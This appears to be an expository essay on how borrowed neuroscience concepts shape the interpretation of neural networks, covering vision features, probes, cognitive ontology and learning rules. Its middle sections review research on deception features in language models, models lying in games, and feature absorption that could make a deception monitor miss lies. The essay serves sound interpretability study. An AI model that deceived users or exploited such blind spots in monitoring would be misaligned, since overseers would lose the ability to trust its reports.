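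Reports of similar cells in mouse visual cortex are therefore accurate, but those cells differ from InceptionV1's detectors in two ways. The detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, while the mouse neurons need a particular pattern on one side. Many of the neurons also respond to other kinds of boundary. Ding and colleagues replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with striped patterns. The preferred image contained a boundary for 99.1% of neurons. The two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The researchers ran this test on the predictive model, not on mice. The model is itself a convolutional network, so it could share some preferences with InceptionV1.

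*On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) cites evidence that complex features appear earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates, and Ding and colleagues want the comparison extended to other species. The two lines of research were also not completely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's co-authors, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's group by 2020. The finding still makes a good case for studying units that fit no existing category. A search limited to known cortical cell types would have missed the detectors in the network, and nobody could have compared them with mouse neurons.

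### When synthesized images mislead

Feature visualizations (synthesized images) are among the main evidence for curve and high-low frequency detectors. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested how far researchers can rely on these visualizations.

They first built networks whose visualizations are false. In a simplified version of their circuit, unit F does the network's normal work, unit D responds to an arbitrary picture, and unit E outputs 0 for photographs and 1 for synthesized images. The unit that researchers want to visualize is

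A = ReLU(F − kE) + ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. With F = 2, D = 7 and k = 100, a photograph gives A = 2 + 0 = 2, so the unit copies F. A synthesized image gives A = 0 + 7 = 7, so it copies D. Geirhos and colleagues used this trick to make a visualization show the Mona Lisa. A simple classifier could do E's job with 99.5% accuracy, and adding such a circuit to InceptionV1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

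To test a network nobody had tampered with, they also compared how the original InceptionV1 processes natural and synthesized images. They synthesized an image for each class in the last layer and examined the activations it produced in earlier layers. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations from photographs of a class were about as similar to those from that class's synthesized image as to those from photographs of other classes. A synthesized crocodile and a photographed one may therefore activate the crocodile output through different paths in the network.

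Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing which images excite a unit most and least is not enough to predict its response to other images, even under many assumptions about the unit, including that it belongs to a trained neural network. Suppose two units both output 1 for a perfect curve and 0 for a blank image, but one outputs 0.9 for dogs and the other 0.1. The same images excite both units most and least, so nobody could use those images to predict how each unit responds to a dog.

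This is a serious objection to naming a unit from its visualization alone. It is a much weaker objection to the curve detectors, because Olah's group also tested them with photographs and drawings, and examined and rebuilt the connections. The comparison of routes concerned units in the last layer, which are much farther from the input than the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues also found many units in residual networks that had normal-looking visualizations but never became active on any training image. They found only 11 such units in InceptionV1. They do not conclude that feature visualization should be abandoned.

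A unit may matter little to a network's output even if its label correctly describes what it responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance, although some selective units have causal effects. It also points out that neuroscientists had already moved from explaining object recognition by single selective cells to studying populations of cells. Researchers working on image networks then followed a very similar path, starting again with single units.

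### Texture instead of shape

A network can contain curve detectors and still not use shape to decide what an object is. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time, and GoogLeNet, which has the same design as InceptionV1, chose it 31% of the time.

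Object-recognition networks often relied more on texture, such as fur or skin, than on outline, although the textbook hierarchy of the visual cortex had encouraged researchers to assume that they assemble objects from contours and parts. The networks could still learn to use shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted with random textures, the share of its choices that matched shape rather than texture rose to 81%. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith showed in 2020 that milder changes to the training images, such as adding blur, noise and colour distortion and cropping less aggressively, could also make networks choose shape most of the time.

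Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could recognize images without assembling objects. Their BagNets process patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard 224 by 224 image. A BagNet scores each patch for every class and averages the scores without using the patches' positions, so it can't take into account whether a dog's nose is above or below its paws. The correct class was still among a BagNet's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues report 88.9% for InceptionV1 on the same measure.

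The success of BagNets means that high accuracy on ImageNet is no evidence that a network recognizes whole objects. It doesn't prove that ordinary networks ignore the arrangement of parts, and BagNets use a newer design than InceptionV1. Tracing connections, as with the dog heads, gives direct evidence of how some parts combine, but it doesn't show how much the network's final answer depends on those connections.

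The texture result no longer holds for some newer models. In 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose shape 87% of the time, and a classifier made from the image generator Imagen reached 99%. Vision transformers treat patches of an image much like tokens of text and have far less of the cortex-inspired structure that Fukushima introduced. Reliance on shape therefore increased with larger models and different training, not with a more cortex-like design. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2024 that, in models that handle both images and text, the wording of the prompt alone could move the share of shape choices between 49% and 72%.

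Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, analysed over 150 models and found that more advanced ones rely more on coarse, low-frequency features. This fits the trend towards shape only loosely, because coarse features include patches of colour as well as outlines.

A network that favors shape over texture may still not recognize objects by their overall shape. Nicholas Baker and James Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in two and flipped the lower half, which preserved much of the local outline but broke up the overall shape. This made recognition harder for people but had little effect on the networks they tested. So a model can reach a human-like score on the conflict images by using pieces of outline.

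### Matching layers to cortical areas

The hierarchy also led researchers to match a network's layers with areas of the visual cortex. They usually predict brain activity from the activations in each layer, then identify which layer best predicts each area. Using human brain scans, Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven found in 2015 that early layers were better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and later layers at predicting activity in later areas.

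A good prediction can depend on information that has nothing to do with recognizing objects. If an early layer and V1 both vary with the contrast of the image, one will predict the other even if neither uses contrast to tell a cat from a dog. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love (2022) therefore used a stricter test:

1. Learn a mapping from activity in a brain area to activations in one layer.
2. Show the person a new image and record the brain activity.
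3. Replace the layer's activations with those calculated from the brain, and let the rest of the network finish.
4. Check whether the network names the object correctly.

In all three datasets that Sexton and Love used, activity from every area along the brain's object-recognition pathway worked best when fed into later layers of the network. If V1 did the same job as an early layer, its activity should have worked best in an early layer. They conclude that even early visual areas contain information about an object's category, and their analysis of timing suggests that later areas send this information back. A one-way hierarchy may therefore be too simple a description of the brain, as well as a misleading one of the network.

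The test could favour later layers simply because brain scans are noisy, and errors introduced at an early layer have many more steps in which to grow before the network answers. This would make a failure in early layers hard to interpret, but it wouldn't restore the original match between brain areas and layers, because predicting activity doesn't show that an area and a layer do the same job.

Good image classifiers also don't always show this match. Soma Nonaka and colleagues (2021) scored 29 networks on how well the order of their layers followed the order of human visual areas. Networks that recognized images more accurately tended to score lower. A researcher who uses the cortex to guess what a middle layer does may therefore have less reason to trust that guess when the classifier is more accurate.

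### Language models and the traditional pipeline

Researchers brought a similar expectation to language models, drawing on linguistics instead of the visual cortex. Older language software often labelled words as nouns or verbs, then analysed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom, and later which expressions referred to the same person or thing. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick reported that BERT, a transformer from Google, represents these steps in the same order.

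They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover each kind of information from BERT's activations. A probe could use all layers up to layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) was the improvement from adding that layer. The average location of the improvements is

E = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

E is the average layer number, weighted by how much the score rises at each layer, so a rise of 10 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 8 gives (20 + 40)/15 = 4. In the 24-layer version of BERT, E was about 3.4 for parts of speech and 9.5 for expressions that refer to the same thing. A second measure, based on how much weight a probe gave to each layer, put all eight kinds of information roughly between layers 12 and 16, which looks much less like a series of separate steps. Tenney and colleagues also found sentences in which BERT revised an early decision, such as a word's part of speech, after later layers had resolved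 the word's meaning.

In 2022, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the claim that grammar and meaning are separated by layer. They found no conclusive support for it, and they found stronger patterns when they also considered a token's position in the sentence and differences between training runs.

Like a localizer, a probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties they didn't need for their task, and in which a probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the information mattered.

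The results of interventions on later models don't fit a strict pipeline well. In 2024 Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several language models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Software that needs grammatical labels before it can analyse a sentence would fail without the labelling step. Transformers withstand such changes better because later layers can still read what earlier ones added to the residual stream.

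Lad and colleagues propose broad stages that differ from the linguist's. Early layers combine pieces of words, the next ones build up features, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last ones sharpen the predictions. In 2025 Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts found that layers in the second half of several newer models contributed much less than those in the first. They also found no sign that the models used more layers on problems with more reasoning steps, as a pipeline that handles one step after another might.

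## Psychological categories as names for features in language models

Linguists define terms such as "noun" and "subject" fairly exactly, so researchers who look for grammar in a language model know what would count as finding it. Words such as "deception", "fear" and "memory" are much vaguer, yet researchers often use them to name features. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether such words correspond to parts of the brain, and many of their arguments apply to features too.

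### The cognitive ontology problem

A cognitive ontology is the list of mental categories, such as memory or emotion, that a science uses to divide up the mind. Brain imaging has given neuroscientists several reasons to doubt that their categories match how the brain is actually divided.

A brain region usually serves many functions. In *Functional ontologies for cognition* (2005), Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed an area on the underside of the left hemisphere that some researchers call the visual word form area. It responds when people read, but also when they name pictures and when blind people read Braille. Price and Friston suggested the label "sensorimotor integration" to cover all these tasks. This label fits more of the evidence but predicts less, because many tasks link perception to action.

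Michael Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010) reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments and found that a typical large cortical region was active in about nine of eleven kinds of task, such as vision, language and reasoning. He argues that brains acquire new abilities mostly by reusing existing circuits. A single function, such as language, also draws on many regions, so regions and functions don't match one to one.

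The categories themselves may also be wrong. In *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), Russell Poldrack imagined that researchers in the 1860s had used brain scanners to search for the mental faculties that phrenologists had tried to locate from the shape of the skull. They would almost certainly have found regions that responded reliably to tasks meant to engage each faculty, and might have taken this as proof that the faculties were real. A stricter test is whether activity in a region distinguishes one category from all the others.

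Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver (2022) describe a circularity that makes psychological categories hard to correct. To decide whether two tasks require the same ability, researchers check whether both use the same mechanism. But no two mechanisms are identical in every detail, so researchers must decide which differences matter and where each mechanism ends. Those decisions depend on which ability they think the tasks require. The same problem arises if one feature in a language model is active for white lies and another for bluffs at poker. The researcher's definition of deception partly determines whether these count as two deception features or as one deception feature and something else.

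Some researchers defend the existing psychological categories, as van Bree (2023) explains in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*. Other neuroscientists want to start from neural data, so that they rely less on inherited assumptions about the mind. The defenders reply that it makes little sense to search for a mechanism before specifying the ability it should explain. This reply is persuasive because even a study that starts from the data needs stimuli, which researchers choose with some categories in mind. Researchers can also correct the existing categories. Patients such as HM and KF led psychologists to revise their account of short-term and long-term memory without abandoning the idea of memory.

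### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process occurred because a region or feature associated with it was active. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) showed that the strength of this inference follows from Bayes' rule. If D means that a passage involves deception and A means that the feature is active, then

P(D | A) = P(A | D) · P(D) / [P(A | D) · P(D) + P(A | not D) · P(not D)]

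Take an invented feature that is active on 80% of passages involving deception and 10% of other passages, and suppose that 2% of all passages involve deception. In 10,000 passages:

- 200 involve deception, and the feature is active on 160 of them.
- 9,800 do not, and the feature is active on 980 of them.

The feature is active on 1,140 passages, but only 160 of them (14%) involve deception. Its activity is still informative, since it raises the probability that a passage involves deception from 2% to 14%.

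The result depends heavily on the share of passages that involve deception. If half of them do, as in many balanced experiments, 89% of the passages that activate the feature involve deception. The feature would look reliable in the experiment but produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. If it were active on 1% of passages without deception instead of 10%, the figure for ordinary text would rise from 14% to 62%, so a good test must include many passages that do not involve deception.

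Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. Using a database of imaging results, he calculated that activity there would raise the probability that a task involved language from 50% to 69%. Such activity is therefore weak evidence that a task involves language, even though the link between Broca's area and language is one of the best known between a brain region and a function.

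### What a "deception" label can mean

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which passages involve deception, but the label has at least four meanings. Each needs its own test cases:

| Meaning | Should activate the feature | Should not activate it |
|---|---|---|
| The word | A dictionary entry for "deception" | A story about a forger that never uses the word |
| The topic | An article on the law of fraud | An article on the law of inheritance |
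| Recognizing deception in others | Ann knows the shop is open but tells Ben it is closed | Ann tells Ben the same thing because she misread the sign |
| The model deceiving | The model gives a false answer in order to mislead the user | The model writes the same false answer for a character in a story the user requested |

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Later studies don't always distinguish these. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), for example, defines deception as deliberately giving a false answer to a prompt that requires one. A model that meets this definition is following instructions and need not mislead anyone.

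*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that automatically labelled deception features rarely activated when models lied in a game, and adjusting these features did not stop the lying. The labels may still have correctly described the topic the features respond to.

*Rift* (2026) tests deception more directly. The researchers told a model that it knew an answer but had to make the user believe something false, and left it to invent the lie. They compared each lie with the model's answer about the same fact when its goal was to help a teammate. They included only the facts that a model knew and lied about, 24 of 35 for Qwen-7B and 11 of 35 for Phi-3. An internal measurement called residual rank was higher for every lie than for the matching truthful answer. Telling the models to hide their deception didn't make it harder to detect.

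Perfect separation is impressive even with so few facts, but it could reflect either of two differences between the prompts. They set different goals, and inventing a plausible falsehood may take more work than recalling a fact. Asking the model to invent wrong options for a quiz would help separate these explanations, because it requires plausible falsehoods without any intention to mislead.

### How researchers produce and test labels

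The word "feature" adds to the confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that it sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a direction in its activations, and sometimes to what that part represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. A sparse autoencoder supplies vehicles, and researchers have to work out the content of each. They usually do so in four steps:

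1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Have a person or another language model describe what the passages have in common.
3. Test the description by using it to predict the feature's activation on unseen text.
4. Steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

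Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + c · w

where w is the feature's direction, with length 1, and c sets the strength and sign of the push.

The strongest examples show only one end of a feature's range. In the invented case, the 100 strongest activations could all come from passages about deception, while the 980 unrelated passages produced weaker ones. Predictions on unseen text can reveal such errors if the test includes weak activations and near misses such as Ann's honest mistake. But like localizers and probes, these predictions can't show that the model uses the feature.

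Steering tests whether changing a feature affects the output, but like other interventions, it can put the model into an unnatural state. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually check only one feature at one strength, and that results from other strengths and combinations can contradict the feature's label.

In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest examples of one feature were reminders that the writer is an AI. Without steering, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Based on the feature's label, adding more of it should keep the rate high, but the rate fell to 0% at a steering strength of c = 1,000. At c = 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, changing the strength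 of a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a coherent voice that spoke as "we".

These results show that a label can describe when a feature is active without describing what steering it does. They don't show that the feature normally produces the philosopher's voice. Activations at that layer of Qwen had an average length of about 1,577, so a push of 500 was already large. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features for similar switches and found no other coherent one, so it is unclear how often labels fail in this way.

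They also suppressed three features together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". When they suppressed any one of them at the same coefficient, the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote sentences with placeholders instead of ingredients or tools. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions. Nothing in the three labels suggests that the model needs these features to write a recipe.

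Researchers also have difficulty measuring whether steered text still makes sense. The usual checks detect loops and unusual lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks could detect no breakdown in text with only a third of the normal variety of words. Researchers who rely on them may mistake damage to the model for evidence supporting a feature's label.

### Different autoencoders, different features

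Even a correct label applies only to the features that one sparse autoencoder found. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the model's activations while keeping its own activations few and small, and several sets of features can satisfy both requirements.

Suppose a model represents deception and politics as two perpendicular directions, d and p, each of length 1, and a passage about a lying politician produces the activation d + p. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reproduces this with two feature activations of 1, for a total of 2. A larger autoencoder could add a feature for the combined direction (d + p)/√2 and reproduce the passage's activation with a single feature activation of √2 (about 1.41), so a penalty on total feature activation favours the combined feature. The larger autoencoder's "deception" feature would then stay at 0 for lying politicians, even though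 both autoencoders reproduce the model's activation exactly.

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. For example, if a feature for political lies takes over those cases from a general feature for lying, someone who uses the general feature to monitor a model could miss political lies altogether.

In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that making an autoencoder larger doesn't produce a final set of basic features. They trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many of them could be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features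 each shared only about 30% of them.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect one true way to divide a network, because different divisions can help with different purposes. A biologist may study the same animal as cells or as organs. This argument is a good defence of having both broad and narrow deception features, but a weaker one of features that appear when an autoencoder is trained from one random start and not from another, since nobody chose that difference for a purpose. Researchers can repeat their analysis with several autoencoders and give more weight to findings that recur.

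### Emotion and persona features

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used sparse autoencoder features from two families of language models to build "emotion spaces", in which nearby positions stand for similar emotions. These spaces predicted how people in several languages rate emotional content, and steering along them changed the emotions the models expressed. The paper concludes that the structure of the models' internal representations matches human emotion.

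The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the title, which claims more. A model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, and to predict that text it needs an accurate representation of how emotions relate. This representation helps the model recognize or express fear, but it doesn't mean that the model is afraid. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) also steers emotion-related features, and the same distinction between representing an emotion and feeling it applies to its title.

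Research on personas has connected such features more closely to behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that were fine-tuned to give wrong answers in one narrow area, such as health or computer code, and then also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared sparse autoencoder features before and after this training. One feature that had become more active responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original model give harmful answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned model made such answers rarer.

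This is a good case for using a psychological label. The researchers found the feature by comparing activations before they named it, and steering changed the behaviour in both directions. The label also suggests that the model had learned to write like a kind of character familiar from its training text, which would explain the behaviour without assuming that the model has a personality of its own.

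*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, starts from the label instead. A researcher describes a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), and another language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The average difference between the resulting activations gives a direction. This subtraction produces a direction for almost any word, so having one isn't evidence that the trait is a natural unit. Shifts in activations along these directions during fine-tuning correlated with changes in the corresponding behaviour, which is stronger evidence.

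### A cognitive map with 270 parcels

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, made the most ambitious attempt so far to give a model a cognitive ontology. They took their method from brain mapping, which divides the cortex into parcels and then links the parcels to mental functions. Their main map describes Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters:

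1. They gathered 5,683 recent papers on language models and extracted 45 abilities, along with the benchmark datasets that the papers used to test them.
2. They ran the model on these datasets, recorded its sparse autoencoder features and discarded those that were rarely active or responded too broadly.
3. They grouped the remaining features by which sentences activated them. This produced 270 parcels, which can span several layers and have no location in space.
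4. Another language model named and described each parcel from its strongest examples, keywords and datasets.
5. They scored the link between each parcel and each ability. Half the score came from activation and steering results, and half from how similar the two written descriptions were.
6. They arranged the abilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

Some of these choices affect what the map can contain. In Gemma2-2B, the filter removed every feature active in 3% of sentences or fewer. It would therefore have removed a perfect deception feature, active only on the 2% of passages in the earlier example, before anyone could name it. The number of parcels also depended partly on their written descriptions. Sun and colleagues tried 10 to 300 parcels and chose 270 using a score, 60% of which came from how good and how distinct the descriptions were.

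The texts that most activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to the texts of other parcels. The parcels are more coherent than chance, but this is a modest test, because features that respond to the same dataset will naturally have similar texts. Versions of the map made with 16 different settings had an average overlap of 0.786, so the grouping was fairly stable. Three human judges accepted 56 of 60 sampled descriptions at least partly.

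In a harder test, a language model read the descriptions and each example from new datasets, then estimated which parcels would be active. For Gemma2-9B-IT, the estimates had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual activity, compared with 0.15 for the best alternative method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.17. The descriptions have some predictive value, but correlations of 0.21 and 0.27 account for only about 4% and 7% of the variation, so a reader who knows a parcel's name still knows little about when it will be active.

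Sun and colleagues also found that, in Gemma2-9B-IT, suppressing the parcel most closely linked to an ability lowered the average probability of each token in the correct answer by about 10%, compared with 3% for unrelated parcels. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 66% and 16%. Some of this difference was due to the method, because steering effects had already helped to determine which parcels were linked to which abilities. In another test, steering moved answers towards a parcel's described function, but for each example the researchers counted only the best result from several steering strengths, and they left out answers that didn't change.

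The map was more successful at changing behaviour. In Gemma2-2B, steering a few parcels raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6% on one benchmark. The rate of sycophantic answers fell by only about 2 percentage points. Even the large effect on refusals is not evidence that the parcels' names are accurate. Sun and colleagues chose the parcels by how their activity differed between good and bad answers, so steering them would have worked just as well without the names.

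Sun and colleagues rely on reverse inference when they use the parcels' names to explain a failure. A parcel named "Self-Pride Recognition" was more active during sycophantic answers, from which they infer greater sensitivity to the user's stance or self-image. But the raw activation of "Mathematical Reasoning Core" increased almost three times as much, and the same reasoning would implausibly make sycophancy a form of mathematical reasoning. The benchmark asks the model to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that users sometimes say they wrote, so both parcels may be responding to such text.

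### Could the list of abilities have failed?

The 45 abilities came from papers about language models, so the list reflects how AI researchers divide up their subject. It includes "knowledge recall", "knowledge extraction" and "information retrieval" as separate abilities, alongside "zero-shot learning" and "controllable generation". A good procedure should be able to show that some of these are the same ability or aren't abilities at all.

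NeuroCogMap's procedure could have produced evidence against particular links between abilities and parcels, but not against the list of abilities. It grouped features without using the names of the abilities, and suppressing the parcels linked to an ability might have done no more harm than suppressing unrelated ones. Some of the tests in the larger models found no significant difference. But because the procedure ranks parcels for every ability, even a meaningless ability would have some parcels at the top. Two names for the same ability could also receive different parcels, since half of each score depends on the wording of the descriptions.

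Poldrack's thought experiment suggests the missing control. Researchers could run the same procedure with a rival list, such as the faculties of nineteenth-century phrenology, or with abilities made by shuffling the datasets. If the resulting maps passed the tests equally well, the original list's success would not be evidence for it.

Other studies have tested their categories more stringently. Han and colleagues grouped tasks by shared units before comparing the groups with domains from neuroscience, so the match could have been poor, as it was for Bhandari and colleagues.

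Sun and colleagues say that the abilities in their categories are defined by tasks and are not direct counterparts of human faculties. For example, a person has to store information and recall it later, whereas a language model may still have the same information in its input and only need to find it there. "Memory" would then be a misleading name for what the model does, even if both succeed at the same test.

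### Beliefs, desires and the question of who is deceiving

Deception usually requires believing one thing and wanting someone else to believe another, not just making a false statement. Beliefs, desires and intentions belong to folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining what people do, so a label that means "the model is deceiving" assumes that folk psychology applies to the model.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question in two. The first part is whether language models have internal states that represent the world. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so Goldstein and Levinstein go through five proposed conditions and argue that language models satisfy each:

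- Information: the states carry information about the world.
- Causal power: the states affect what the system does.
- Reasoning: the system combines them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Structure: relations between the states mirror relations between the things they represent, as with colours or directions.
- Selection: a process such as evolution or training produced them because they were useful.

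Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Probes could still decode from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might have computed this from the moves itself, so the researchers also edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence that the model used the information.

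The second part of the question is whether models have stable dispositions to act, which anything with desires must have. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but consider the evidence inconclusive. They reject three general objections: that models lack senses, that they only predict the next word, and that they rely on memorization.

Critics worry that people see minds too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Users attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists through long conversations with today's models. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy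 can decline in long conversations, and that even consistent text wouldn't prove the attribution correct, because a better imitation would strengthen the illusion.

This criticism applies more to judgments based on conversation than to the Othello experiment, which examined activations and intervened on them. Freire and colleagues also accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be justified. But their warning applies to feature labels, because these usually come from a person, or a model trained on human text, looking for a meaningful pattern in a handful of passages.

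Even if a model represents the world, a given feature in it may not be a belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to reveal whether a model regards a statement as true. The probes failed to generalize in basic ways, for example to sentences containing "not", although a probe that tracks belief should reverse its answer when a sentence is negated.

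Whether models can deceive therefore depends largely on the part of the question Goldstein and Levinstein leave open. As an alternative, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot plays a role, so the beliefs and desires belong to a character. On this view, "deception" could correctly describe what the character does without implying that the model itself wants anything.

Experiments can help distinguish a model that gives false answers to serve a goal from one that imitates a deceitful style, even if they don't settle what a desire is. A model with a goal should switch to the truth when the truth would serve that goal better, and should find a new falsehood when the user already knows the first one is false. A model that imitates a style may keep producing falsehoods that no longer help. The label "deception" would be much better justified for a feature that followed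 these changes across many games, and that could be suppressed without impairing the model's factual knowledge, than for one named from the examples that activate it most strongly.

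## Expecting artificial networks to learn under biological limits

Researchers borrow expectations from biology about how networks learn, as well as labels such as "deception" for what trained networks contain. They may assume that a network strengthens connections between units that are active together, learns best from easy material first, becomes less flexible with age, or needs about as much experience as a child. They can test these assumptions directly by retraining a network from scratch under different conditions.

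### Hebbian and gradient updates

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest formula for this idea is

Δw = η · x · y

where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit and η is the learning rate. All the information it needs is available at the connection itself.

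Gradient descent needs information from elsewhere in the network. Take a linear unit with output y = w · x, which passes through a second weight v to give the network's answer, v · y. Let e be the error (the answer minus the target) and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient update is then

Δw = −η · e · v · x

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, x and y are both 1, and the error is 0.5.

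| Downstream weight v | Answer | Target | Hebbian update | Gradient update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| +2 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The answer is too high in both cases. Raising w lowers it when v is negative, and lowering w lowers it when v is positive. The two units are equally active in both cases, so their joint activity doesn't explain w's value.

Gradient descent sets a weight according to its effect on the loss, so an explanation of the weight has to include what later layers do with the signal. Someone who thinks in Hebbian terms might overlook this and conclude that a network learned a large positive weight between two units because the things those units detect often occur together. That description is sometimes sensible, as with InceptionV1's curve detectors, which have positive weights from earlier detectors of the same orientation.

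### Whether brains could use backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates these gradients by starting from the error and working back through the layers. In 1989 Francis Crick argued that brains were very unlikely to use it, because information would have to travel rapidly backwards along a neuron's axon from its synapses. Another difficulty is that the change to w in the formula depends on v, the strength of a different connection further on, and a synapse has no obvious way to receive that value.

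Later work made the idea less implausible. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn when errors travel back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. In the example, a fixed number b would replace v in the update. If v is 2 and b is 3, the update is −0.15 instead of −0.1, still in the right direction. If b has the wrong sign, the update initially increases the error, but during training the forward weights tend to come into rough agreement with the feedback weights. However, in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and related methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

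In a 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues suggested that feedback connections might nudge neurons towards better activity. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without the nudge could then serve as a local error signal. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that brains may follow a different principle, prospective configuration, in which the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning and then changes its weights to preserve that activity.

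Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation corrects the expectation of sound by changing weights that the expectation of smell also uses, so the bear expects less smell too. Prospective configuration adjusts other weights at the same time to keep the expectation of smell intact. In their simulations, prospective configuration caused less interference than backpropagation and learned better in several conditions that animals face, such as seeing one example at a time.

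Researchers dispute whether brains use backpropagation, but the answer can't limit what artificial networks learn, because those networks do use it. Proof that brains use it too wouldn't show that brains and artificial networks reach the same solutions, since their wiring, goals and experience would still differ. Different learning rules can also produce similar results from similar data. For example, Olshausen and Field's sparse code produced the same kind of striped filters as convolutional networks.

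### The direct-fit argument

Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks belong to one family of learners, although they learn by different rules. In their view, both adjust a vast number of parameters until their behaviour fits the world, without discovering the simple rules behind it. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which also produces good solutions without understanding them.

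The argument depends on the difference between interpolation (predicting cases that lie between known examples) and extrapolation (predicting cases outside their range). Suppose the true rule is y = x², and a learner joins the correct values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with straight lines. At 1.5 it predicts 2.5 instead of 2.25. With known points every 0.1, the largest error between 0 and 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. But if the learner extends the last of these shorter lines to x = 10, it predicts about 50 instead of 100. More examples between 0 and 3 make interpolation almost perfect but barely help with extrapolation.

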